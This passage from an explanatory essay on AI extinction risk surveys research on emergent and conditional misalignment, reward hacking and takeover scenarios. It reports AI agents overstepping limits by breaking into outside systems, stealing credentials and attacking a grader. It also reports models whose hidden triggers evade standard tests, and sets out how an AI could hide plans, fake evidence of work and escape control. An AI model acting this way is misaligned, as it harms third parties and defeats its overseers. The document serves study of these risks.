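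Betley and colleagues also ran two comparisons. A model trained on secure code did not become hostile, and apparently a model trained on insecure code that users had requested for teaching didn't either. Training on insecure code seemed to make a model hostile only when the assistant in the training examples slipped in security holes that users hadn't asked for.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI got the same effect by training models on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. A model trained on wrong answers about cars suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong advice produced slightly more misalignment than cartoonishly wrong advice. The researchers also trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by rewarding wrong answers rather than giving it examples of them.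 Rewards carry far less information than thousands of written examples, yet the model still became broadly misaligned. This suggests that the model already had this disposition and that it was easy to bring out.

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but of 12 open models trained on insecure code, only two showed it in both of their training runs. Those two models each have more than 200 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. When the effect does occur, it can be severe. Asked to complete a sentence about what it would do to someone who had betrayed its trust, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but after training on insecure code it described making the person beg for their life and then shooting them.

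### A character from fiction?

A popular explanation for why bad code would lead to murder fantasies is that the model infers what kind of character it is supposed to play. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a language model as something like an author. By learning to predict human writing, it learns to simulate a huge cast of people, fictional characters and fictional robots. Later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. The model then treats each new training example as evidence about what this assistant is like.

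Bayes' rule shows how strong such evidence can be:

P(malicious | reply) = P(reply | malicious) × P(malicious) / P(reply)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assistant has a 1% chance of being a malicious character. A malicious character plants an unrequested security hole in half of its replies, and a decent one does so in one reply out of a thousand. Seeing one planted hole raises the chance that the assistant is malicious from 1% to about 83%. But if the user asked for insecure code, both characters would write it, so the chance stays at 1%. Training does not literally do this calculation, but the example shows why the teaching version of the data had such a different effect.

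Wang and colleagues looked for the character inside GPT-4o by comparing the model before and after the bad training. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. One feature that had become more active normally responds to quotations from morally dubious characters, so they named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made an ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. Several other important features were related to sarcasm. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for the origins of similar features in open models and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

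When someone gave Claude Opus 4 the beginning of a private thought about hiding its secret goal, the model continued that the goal was making paperclips. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that training rewarded this, and think the model borrowed a stock AI villain from its training data. Pinker regards the paper-clip machine as a fantasy, but if Marks and colleagues are right, even a fantasy can affect what a model writes.

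Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model switches to an evil character. They measured how closely each test question resembled the training examples in the internal activity of the original model. After training, questions closer to the examples drew more evil answers (the average rank correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73). Models that were only instructed to play a villain did not show this pattern. When the researchers changed the format of the training data but not its content, for example by turning medical advice into code, misalignment fell by an average of 52.5%. This may help explain why training on insecure code has so little effect on most smaller models, while a team led by Edward Turner got misaligned answers 40% of the time from a model with only 14 billion parameters.

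Attempts to suppress the supposed persona have also had inconsistent effects. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports one experiment in which removing it during a light form of fine-tuning cut misalignment from 4.75% to 1.6%. In another, steering the model away from it during full fine-tuning raised misalignment from about 24% to about 51%. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the cause is still an open question, and other researchers look for it in the intent the data implies or in the training process itself.

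Li and colleagues have good evidence against a wholesale change of character, but their results are compatible with a villainous character that appears only in some settings, which could still do harm. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts, so many of these answers do express malice in the ordinary sense. But they are mostly short pieces of text, and playing a villain for a paragraph is very different from pursuing a villain's aims for months. An agent with access to a company's computers could, however, play the villain through its actions as well as its writing.

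### Remedies that can hide the problem

Emergent misalignment looked easy to fix at first. Wang and colleagues brought their misaligned GPT-4o almost back to normal with about 120 examples of secure code, and correct health advice worked nearly as well. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learn to write insecure code before they become hostile, so a developer can stop training in between. Where misalignment occurred, stopping early avoided it and kept an average of 93% of the new skill. Another remedy is inoculation prompting, in which developers change the training requests to ask for the bad behaviour, so that the behaviour is weaker evidence of a bad character.

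Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, showed that such cures can appear to work while misalignment remains. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when they changed a prompt so that the user complained of being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

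The same thing happened with code. When insecure code made up 20% of the training data and harmless conversations the rest, fewer than 0.4% of answers to ordinary questions were misaligned. The rate rose to 22.3% when the instructions asked for answers in a format that resembled the code examples. Training on 10,000 harmless examples after the bad training did not remove the effect. After inoculation prompting, instructions similar in form to the original prompt could trigger misaligned answers even when they meant the opposite.

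Dubiński and colleagues still think these remedies are worth using, since they also reduce the rate of bad answers when a trigger is present. But a developer who runs only the standard tests would conclude that the hostility had gone. Wang and colleagues found a hint of the same problem a year earlier. In their mixtures, the toxic-persona feature became more active when only 5% of the data was bad, while the model still scored zero for misalignment. Looking inside a model may therefore catch some problems that questioning it misses.

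### What happens in larger training runs

These experiments use small, artificial datasets, and no developer would deliberately train an assistant on poisoned fish recipes. A more realistic danger is reward hacking, in which a model learns to cheat on its training tasks because cheating earns a high score. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Anthropic model on 80 sets of tasks that they knew it could cheat on. In later simulations, the model stole login details and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. It also gave advice about biological weapons because a grader would reward that advice. The version they started from had never made an unauthorised attack.

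This is bad, but it doesn't look much like malice. The model's written reasoning was about satisfying the grader. Where there was no clear grader, or nothing to gain by misbehaving, it appeared aligned, and the researchers found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself. In terms of the previous section's inequality, the weight on harm to people had fallen close to zero, but there is no evidence that it had become negative. Wang and colleagues had seen something similar in a model trained to cheat on programming problems, which became more deceptive but scored zero on their main test of misalignment.

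Anthropic investigated four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. It then used login details leaked by one of those systems to enter a security company's database. It kept writing that everything was simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was not. Anthropic blames recklessness and biased reasoning, and found no goals beyond the assigned exercise.

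A deployed system has also shown something closer to a hostile persona. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes the brief period when xAI's chatbot Grok sometimes called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic comments. Grok did not try to carry out a plan, however. So far, openly hostile models have mostly just talked, and the real damage has come from models that were trying to finish a task.

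### Wrong goals or random errors?

A model that wanted to harm people would be most dangerous if it kept wanting to. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a project from an Anthropic fellowship programme, tested whether models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing something different every time. They gave models the same task repeatedly, usually at least 30 times, and divided the average error into two parts:

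error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 7 has an average squared error of 9, all from bias, so its incoherence is 0. If it instead answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half, its average squared error is still 9, but all from variance, so its incoherence is 1. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used a version of this formula that works with probabilities.

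The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and safety questionnaires. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. The pattern also held when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, so difficulty doesn't fully explain it.

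Model size had a less consistent effect. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions and somewhat less coherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a simple optimiser, a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, their bias shrank faster than their variance, so they learned the right goal faster than they learned to pursue it steadily. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

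The blogger RobertM criticized both the paper's measure and its conclusion in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. The measure is a ratio, so a model that almost never errs can count as highly incoherent, while a broken one that always gives the same answer counts as perfectly coherent. He also argues that in most of the experiments larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones. The research team replied, accepting that some of the writing had overstated what the results mean for alignment and suggesting "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* adds that the experimental results are also compatible with other conclusions.

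Emergent misalignment shows why the incoherence measure offers little reassurance about malice. A model might give a hostile answer to some question in 6% of attempts. If a hostile answer scores 1 and a harmless one scores 0, with 0 as the target, the error is 0.06, bias² is 0.0036 and variance is 0.0564. Variance makes up 94% of the error, so the model counts as 94% incoherent. Yet each hostile attempt could contain a coherent plan for doing harm. A long attack depends on whether the model stays on course within one attempt, which the research team acknowledged it had not studied. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours of active work, long enough to do considerable damage.

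The study also concerns tasks whose training objective the researchers considered more or less right. Hägele and colleagues say that if developers reward the wrong thing, bias could come to dominate as models improve. Qi, Wright and colleagues did roughly this on purpose, and their model chased rewards persistently. The study's results are evidence against the idea of a machine that secretly pursues a single goal in everything it does, but they are much weaker evidence against a model that has learned to cheat.

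### People who intend harm

Human malice is easier to establish, since some people already want to kill large numbers of others. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) notes that when such people misuse AI, the system may work exactly as its designers intended. In a new round of its goal-conflict experiments, Anthropic (2026) calls a model's carrying out of a harmful request "harmful compliance" and distinguishes it from a model acting on its own motives.

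An AI-assisted biological attack requires someone who wants to cause mass illness and gets help from a model, either by evading its safeguards or by using one that has none. The model supplies knowledge or solves problems that would have stopped the attacker. The attacker still has to obtain materials, do the laboratory work, and release something that spreads faster than the authorities can respond. AI mostly helps with knowledge, so its effect depends on how many would-be attackers lack only that. Grey and Segerie worry that one motivated person with AI could do what used to require a team of experts.

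Trials of this kind of help have given mixed results. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes a test in which people wrote plans for acquiring biological weapons. Those with the model scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those with only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices did laboratory work over several weeks. Of those with AI help, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference that chance could easily explain. However, the group with AI did somewhat better on most individual tasks.

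A good plan is evidently much easier to get from a model than practical skill. The laboratory trial is the better evidence about an attack by beginners, but few people in either group succeeded, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. It is also weak evidence about trained biologists, who already have the practical skill. Both trials used models from 2025, and today's are considerably more capable.

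Cyberattacks have fewer physical obstacles. An attacker has to find a weakness, get in, extend their access and steal or disrupt something, and a model can help at every stage. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, with the model doing 80–90% of the work. Only a few of the attacks succeeded, and Claude sometimes invented results. The 2026 incidents are stronger evidence of capability because the models got into real systems with hardly any human direction.

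However, they were running without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its public models. Anthropic later tested the filters it ships with Claude Fable 5 and found that they would have blocked the three incidents it had studied closely. An ordinary criminal would therefore have to get past such filters or use a model without them. Neither a cyberattack nor an epidemic is an existential catastrophe by itself, and whether any pathogen could kill everyone is a separate question.

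### Seizing power with loyal AI

A small group could also use AI to take over a country, a threat Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They argue that ordinary coups are vulnerable because they need many people to cooperate. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and officials can resign, leak plans or work slowly. If AI systems could do those people's jobs, a leader would no longer need their consent.

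Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways people could use AI to seize power. The head of a government or company could replace staff with AI systems that openly obey one person. Someone who helps build the systems could give them a secret loyalty, which would stay hidden until they were running armed forces or government offices. Or a few people at a leading AI company could have exclusive access to systems that give far better help with weapons, strategy and hacking than any others.

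Conditional misalignment makes the secret loyalty more believable. Dubiński and colleagues produced models that behaved well on standard tests and badly when particular cues appeared, and a plotter could choose those cues. Wang and colleagues warn that an attacker could poison training data with examples that look innocent. In this way, a malicious person could make a model malicious. But producing a few hostile answers about fishing trips is much easier than building an army that passes every inspection and then reliably changes sides on command.

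The scenario also requires AI systems that can replace soldiers and officials, and institutions that hand those jobs over without keeping independent checks. Rival groups might have capable AI of their own. As countermeasures, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose training AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, auditing them for hidden loyalties, and spreading access to the most powerful capabilities among several institutions.

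A successful coup would not cause extinction, since at least the new rulers would survive, and they may well want subjects. It would permanently disempower everyone else only if nobody could ever remove those rulers. Past dictators have died, quarrelled with their generals or lost the army's support. Loyal AI could remove the last two dangers, and a dictator might even have it obey a chosen successor.

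### Removing the human malice

None of these scenarios depends on a malevolent machine, but whether they depend on human malice depends on what counts as malice. A person who seizes power, or a government that attacks a rival's power grid, may harm thousands without wanting harm for its own sake. The table therefore separates malice in this narrow sense from any intention to harm or dominate.

| Scenario | Without a wish to harm for its own sake | Without any intention to harm or dominate | Unintended version |
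|---|---|---|---|
| Biological attack | Changes: fewer people have a motive, but some would kill as a means to an end | Falls | A laboratory accident |
| Cyberattack | Survives: theft, spying and war are motives enough | Falls | An AI agent breaks into systems while doing its task |
| Seizure of power | Survives: the aim is to rule | Falls | Power concentrates without a plot |

A laboratory accident could cause an outbreak without anyone intending harm. AI might speed up legitimate research on dangerous pathogens, or allow more laboratories to do it, and one of them might let a pathogen escape. But an attacker can choose the most harmful pathogen, release it in several places and try again after a failure. An accident usually starts in one place, and whoever is responsible will normally want to help contain it. Removing malice therefore makes an equally severe outbreak less likely, and it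 weakens the case for extinction more than the case for a recoverable disaster.

An unintended cyberattack has already happened on a small scale, when Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real security company that nobody had told it to attack. As with biology, it matters whether there is an enemy. The model stopped when researchers reran the episode with unmistakable evidence that the systems were real, but the same evidence would hardly stop an army.

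Removing malice changes the seizure-of-power scenario the least. Grey and Segerie describe how competition and the gradual adoption of AI could concentrate control over it in fewer and fewer hands, with responsibility spread so widely that nobody has planned the result. A company that tolerates harm because it is profitable would add to this without malice. People could still lose their influence permanently, whether or not anyone meant to take it away. But a dictator works to stay in power, and if no one is doing that, something else must prevent people from ever reversing the change.

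## How powerful would an AI have to be to take over?

An AI that ignores people's wishes is only a nuisance if people can switch it off, so a takeover scenario needs an AI with power as well as bad goals. Critics complain that these scenarios barely explain how a clever program becomes a machine that can do anything.

### The argument from physical limits

Pinker's version of the complaint rests on his picture of intelligence as a set of gadgets. He argues in the Popular Science essay that each gadget needs knowledge about its own kind of problem, and that knowledge comes from proposing explanations and testing them against the world. A faster computer can't speed up a drug trial, for example. He contrasts real thinkers with Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that calculates the future from the position and momentum of every particle. A machine that had read the whole internet would still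 know far less than the demon.

The computer scientist Ramez Naam, whom Pinker quotes, applies the point to self-improvement. He imagines a superintelligent AI that designs a better microprocessor in an instant and then has to manufacture it. Chip factories need a lot of energy, materials from all over the world, and rooms with airlocks and filters, all of which take time to obtain, build and test. Pinker adds that such a machine would remain "an impotent brain in a vat" without human cooperation.

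A formula that engineers call Amdahl's law shows how much this matters. Suppose that thinking takes up a share f of each round of improvement, and physical work takes up the rest. If an AI thinks s times faster than people do, the whole round speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

If thinking takes up half the time needed to improve an AI, even an infinitely fast thinker would only double the pace, and if it takes up nine tenths, the gain is at most tenfold. An intelligence explosion within hours is therefore possible only if improvement involves almost no physical work. Some software improvements might meet that condition, since they don't require a factory, but researchers usually have to test them, and the tests take time on chips.

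Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued in a 2025 paper that the fear of extinction by AI rests on three fallacies. One is omnipotence, the idea that superior intelligence would give a machine unlimited power over the physical world. He is surely right that it would not, but this point refutes only the scenarios that need unlimited power.

### Does more intelligence bring more power?

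Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, but she argues that a machine somewhat cleverer than one person might gain little more power than one person has. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in modern America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob owes his power to what millions of other people discovered and built, and to the banks and communications that let strangers work together.

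Her best example is the Manhattan Project, which took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with a scientist as exceptionally intelligent as John von Neumann working on it. Today, having an IQ of 130 rather than an average one seems to raise a person's income by only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year. Power also depends on whether others employ you, pay you, trust you and let you own things, and an AI's wages would probably go to its owners. Large corporations can do far more than any individual, and they also seek power, yet people mostly keep them under control.

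But Grace also guesses that AI systems will be better than people at drawing on humanity's stock of knowledge and at coordinating. If so, they would have more of what makes Bob powerful.

Alexander answered Pinker that AI only has to become more intelligent than people. He also has a good reply to the theory of gadgets, which is that the AI models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without special training in either. He accepts that progress will level off eventually, but sees no reason to expect that just below the human level.

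He doesn't specify which people the AI has to surpass. Being more capable than any one person is very different from being more capable than everyone together, and Grace points out that people will have advanced AI tools of their own. To overcome everyone, an AI would have to be extraordinarily clever, or there would have to be an enormous amount of it.

### Takeover stories, from the most power to the least

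| Story | What the AI must be able to do | What it needs from people |
|---|---|---|
| Instant self-improvement | Redesign itself repeatedly within hours or days, without waiting for new chips or long experiments | Computers and electricity, and nobody watching closely |
| Overnight nanotechnology | Design working molecular machines almost without experiments | A laboratory that makes molecules to order, and someone to mix them |
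| Covert escape and build-up | Hide its plans, copy itself to other computers, get money, and run research for months without detection | Servers, laboratories, and helpers it has hired or deceived |
| Very many human-level copies | Do what a skilled person can do at a computer, in huge numbers, and coordinate secretly | Companies that run the copies and give them access, and allies who hold property for them |
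| Many limited agents | Divide up tasks and pass each one to an agent that can do it | Shared communication standards, widespread adoption, and specialists for physical work |

The top two rows come from older work, which Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, summarised in 2022 in the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. Bostrom imagined an AI with "cognitive superpowers". It could improve its own design until it had incredible abilities, hack software worldwide, manipulate people, and invent weapons quick and cheap to build but able to overpower any army.

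Self-improvement has now begun, though it isn't instant. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build its successors. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, spent part of August to October inside Anthropic with access to internal data. It estimated that the company's models were improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate on well-specified tasks (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to *Anthropic, Others Warn of AI Acceleration* (2026) in the news digest seldon.report. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI-assisted research and found no bottleneck that would stop it from compounding. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement.

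Some signs of runaway self-improvement, nicknamed "foom", have appeared since Pinker wrote in 2018 that "there are no signs of foom". METR found that faster growth in computing power did not explain them, so progress evidently doesn't have to wait for more chips to be made at every step. But a doubled pace of progress is far from an overnight explosion, and manufacturing still limits how fast new hardware arrives. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

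The nanotechnology scenario requires a more powerful AI. In one version by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order. It then persuades somebody to mix the proteins, which assemble themselves into a microscopic factory. The AI needs very few helpers, but its design has to work almost the first time. Calculation can sometimes replace laboratory work, as when the program AlphaFold predicts the shape of a protein. But AlphaFold learned from decades of laboratory measurements, and nobody has made such measurements of self-assembling factories. An AI that had to proceed by trial and error would need staff, equipment and time, so the scenario would become one of covert build-up.

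Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares told a story of that kind in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A company leaves a new AI called Sable working on mathematics problems overnight. Sable concludes that it could get more of what it wants if it were free, and hides this from its makers. It copies itself onto outside computers, acquires money, and hires or manipulates people who mostly don't know whom they are working for. Later it arranges the release of a virus that gives huge numbers of people cancer, and people desperate for treatments give it more computers and robots. Yudkowsky and Soares present this as an illustration, since they think a real superintelligence would find a better way to take over.

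For most of the story, Sable is far from omnipotent. It has to wait, pay for things and rely on people to act for it, so it must keep a secret for months while dealing with many people, any of whom might talk. Karnofsky suggests that an AI could manage this by winning allies through lies, threats or sincere promises of good treatment later, and having them rent servers and buy property so that its base looked like an ordinary business. Or it could stay on a company's own servers and fake evidence that it was doing useful work.

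The Medicare incident gives some support to the idea that Sable could escape notice, because OpenAI did not email the Australian agency until almost three months after its agent had entered the portal. But escaping notice during a brief intrusion is much easier than running a secret organisation. Sable would also have to avoid mistakes that its helpers, banks or rivals could recognise, and nobody has seen an AI sustain such an operation.

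### Counting the copies

Karnofsky doesn't think the danger depends on superintelligence. He imagines AI systems that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do, and no more. He sets aside why they might turn against people and asks only whether they would win if they did. They might, he argues, because there could be so many of them:

number of copies = available computing power / computing power that one copy uses

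He assumed that training the first such system would take 10³⁰ calculations, and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ calculations a second. Once training is over, the developer can use the same computers to run copies. 10³⁰ calculations would run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or roughly 300 million years, or 300 million copies for a year each. That many copies would equal about 6% of the world's working-age population and more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, or find ways to run on fewer.

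These figures were guesses about a system built around 2036 and are now mainly of historical interest. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, AI chips equivalent to 12 to 16 million Nvidia H100s were probably running worldwide at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists the H100's theoretical speed as about 2 × 10¹⁵ calculations a second. Even at that speed, which chips rarely reach in practice, all of them together would have needed 12 to 16 months to complete Karnofsky's one training run.

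*How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) makes a similar estimate for a real company and a real model, GPT-5. The calculation is in tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes.

1. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s for running its models. From this and from ChatGPT's message counts, they estimated that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day.
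2. A person thinks at about 380 words a minute, which comes to some 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Dividing 19 trillion by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers.
3. GPT-5 often needs more tokens than a person for the same job. On software tasks that take a person an hour, it typically used between 100,000 and 1 million, or between 800,000 and 8 million for a full working day. That gives between 2.4 and 24 million workers.
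4. Combining the two methods gave a median of 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

These are workers only for tasks that GPT-5 could do, and in 2025 it could not do most people's whole jobs.

Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* estimates that the capacity to run AI agents has grown faster than raw computing power, which grew 2.6-fold. If OpenAI kept up with the industry, and if its newer models need no more computing per job, the estimate of 7 million rises to roughly 32 million in late 2026. Both conditions are doubtful, and the interval now runs from about 2 million to more than a billion. Karnofsky's 300 million is within it, though well above the middle. In a January 2026 essay described by Quartz, Amodei calls the same idea a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of systems that are each smarter than a Nobel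 laureate. That assumes much more capable copies than Karnofsky's argument does.

A large number of copies is not yet an army, because they are busy working for customers. Grace makes this point about AI labour in general, much of which would go to the tasks people intended. The labour available for a takeover is closer to

copies × share that join × share of their effort they can hide

If 1% of 32 million copies joined a conspiracy and each could secretly spend a tenth of its effort on it, they would do the work of 32,000 full-time workers. If all the copies joined and worked on it openly and full-time, there would be a thousand times as many workers. Karnofsky expects something like the second case to follow the first. He compares the AIs to people before a revolution, who avoid doomed attacks until they see a chance to win together. Copies of one model have had the same training, so they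 might all reach the same conclusion at the same time. But Hägele and colleagues found that a model given the same task repeatedly can fail in different ways. A conspiracy would not stay secret for long if some members changed their minds each time they considered it.

An escaped AI could also run copies of itself. The estimate by Denain and colleagues implies about 15 workers per H100. Ten thousand of these chips, fewer than one in a thousand of those running at the end of 2025, would support about 150,000 workers, more than Grace's figure for the Manhattan Project. The true number could be as low as 8,000 or as high as 6 million. Karnofsky worries about this even if people deliberately run few AIs, because the unused computers would then be, in Carl Shulman's phrase, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". At present, most of these computers are in use. Sevilla (2026) finds in *Is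 a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens is growing much faster than supply, so anyone stealing large amounts of computing time would be taking it from waiting customers.

### Intelligence spread over many agents

The last story in the table requires the least capability from any single AI. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest that artificial general intelligence (AGI) may first appear in a network of limited agents. They call this "patchwork AGI". In their example, one agent plans a financial report, a second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes code to analyse the trends. The first agent then assembles the report, which none of the four could have produced alone.

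Costs favour a patchwork of AI agents, since a business rarely needs the most capable model for every task. The agents need common standards for finding and instructing one another, which companies already supply. Tomašev and colleagues think the group's general ability could build up gradually or appear suddenly when somebody introduces a better system for assigning tasks. They also think people might not notice at once. Humans could be part of the patchwork too, doing narrow or physical jobs while the agents set the objectives.

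If Tomašev and colleagues are right, Pinker's description of intelligence as a set of gadgets offers little protection, because a network can connect the gadgets. But their paper is about how general intelligence might arise, and a takeover requires more than that. Agents that belong to rival companies and serve different customers have no common aim. The paper notes that groups such as corporations can have aims that differ from those of their members, so a network of agents could develop a shared aim, but this doesn't explain why that aim would involve seizing control. Copies of a single model seem more likely to act together than a market of specialists, so a takeover by specialists requires the strongest assumptions about coordination, even though it assumes the least ability.

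### The swarm and the internet

In 2026 a group of AI agents did act together against outsiders. Amodei describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had asked them to attack these targets, which had nothing to do with their task. Some sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and they also tried to break into the program that was grading them. Amodei calls the swarm a "fanatically devoted collective". Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal.

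He then warns that, within six to twelve months, a swarm like this might be able to seize the whole internet with a lasting botnet, a network of hijacked computers under common control. The journalist Carl Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, summarises the warning as "AI could potentially take over the entire internet in 6-12 months". This summary omits an important condition, that the swarm would be more capable than OpenAI's but about as badly misaligned. Amodei published his essay in September 2026, so he meant the period from March to September 2027. He gives no calculation for it, though he sees unreleased models and internal test results that few others do.

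Amodei puts the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. That would be catastrophic for many businesses, but it is less than 1% of what the world economy produces in a year. Most hijacked computers would be too weak to run a leading AI model, so a botnet would extend the swarm's reach without adding much to its intelligence. But it would give an escaped AI a place to persist that no single company can switch off, which the AI needs for a covert build-up.

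The hacking itself no longer requires a leading company's model. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a controlled test of GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download. It built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. Faster updates would close that particular gap, and defenders can use the same models to find weaknesses first.

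| Ability | What AI systems have done by late 2026 | What a takeover would add |
|---|---|---|
| Improving AI | Roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic | Several more rounds of acceleration, in the stories that rely on it |
| Breaking into computers | Entered real companies' systems with hardly any human direction | Lasting control of many important systems at once |
| Coordinating | Acted as one group in OpenAI's swarm | Secret cooperation for months, perhaps between different companies' models |
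| Working in large numbers | Done work equal to that of millions of people, for customers | The same labour directed against people |
| Controlling physical resources | No known case of an AI holding a factory or weapons against its owners | Enough of both to withstand an attack |

The first four rows have changed a great deal since Pinker wrote in 2018, and the last has changed much less. This is roughly what we would expect from Naam's argument.

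### What a decisive advantage still requires

Instant self-improvement and overnight nanotechnology, as described, require an omnipotent AI because both skip experiments and manufacturing. Slower versions are still possible without omnipotence, but they give people months or years to notice and respond. The covert build-up and many-copies scenarios don't require omnipotence, since the AIs in them take time, spend money and meet resistance. The patchwork scenario doesn't require it either, but it is a takeover scenario only if the agents come to share a goal. In all of these scenarios, the AIs still need a decisive advantage over the opposition they actually face.

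Part of that opposition would be other AIs. Franzen expects people to have comparably powerful systems on their side, and if he is right, an AI would have to defeat those too. Karnofsky thinks a balance of power between companies or governments would not help if their AIs preferred to cooperate with one another against people. Neither view has had a real test, since the agents in OpenAI's swarm came from one company and faced no organised resistance from other AIs. A takeover is much harder if the models differ in their training and loyalties than if a handful of similar models run most of the economy, in which case the system people rely on for defence may also be the one attacking them.

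The AIs would also have to survive discovery. Computers are easier to find than guerrillas, and Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10% to China. Those two governments could therefore shut down most of it if they agreed to, knew which machines mattered and could cope without them. Karnofsky answers that AIs could build a well-defended base with enough destructive power to deter an attack, as some small countries have done. That would protect them, but to control the world they would also need to disable most other armed forces or take over the equipment those forces rely on.

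An AI would still depend on power stations, chip factories and repair crews. If it killed everyone before robots could do all this work, it would soon stop running, so to keep running it would first have to automate much of industry, as happens in *AI 2027*. Permanently disempowering people would require less automation, because the AI could keep them alive and working, under threat or for pay, while it made the decisions. Physical limits are therefore a stronger reason to doubt deliberate extinction than to doubt loss of control. They are a weaker reason still if people hand over the factories because machines run them better, since the AI would then have no opposition to overcome.

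## Could humanity die out without anyone aiming at it?

Extinction seems to need a deliberate killer more than the other outcomes do. A conqueror can stop killing once people give up, but extinction requires everyone to die, including people who live far from any battlefield or power station.

### What RAND found

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, examines whether AI could kill everyone. The researchers began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They then looked for a counterexample, counting only scenarios in which no humans survived. Michael Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they asked only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try.

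"On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence" found no plausible way for an AI to wipe out humanity with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads, people are too numerous and scattered for the explosions to reach them all. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland.

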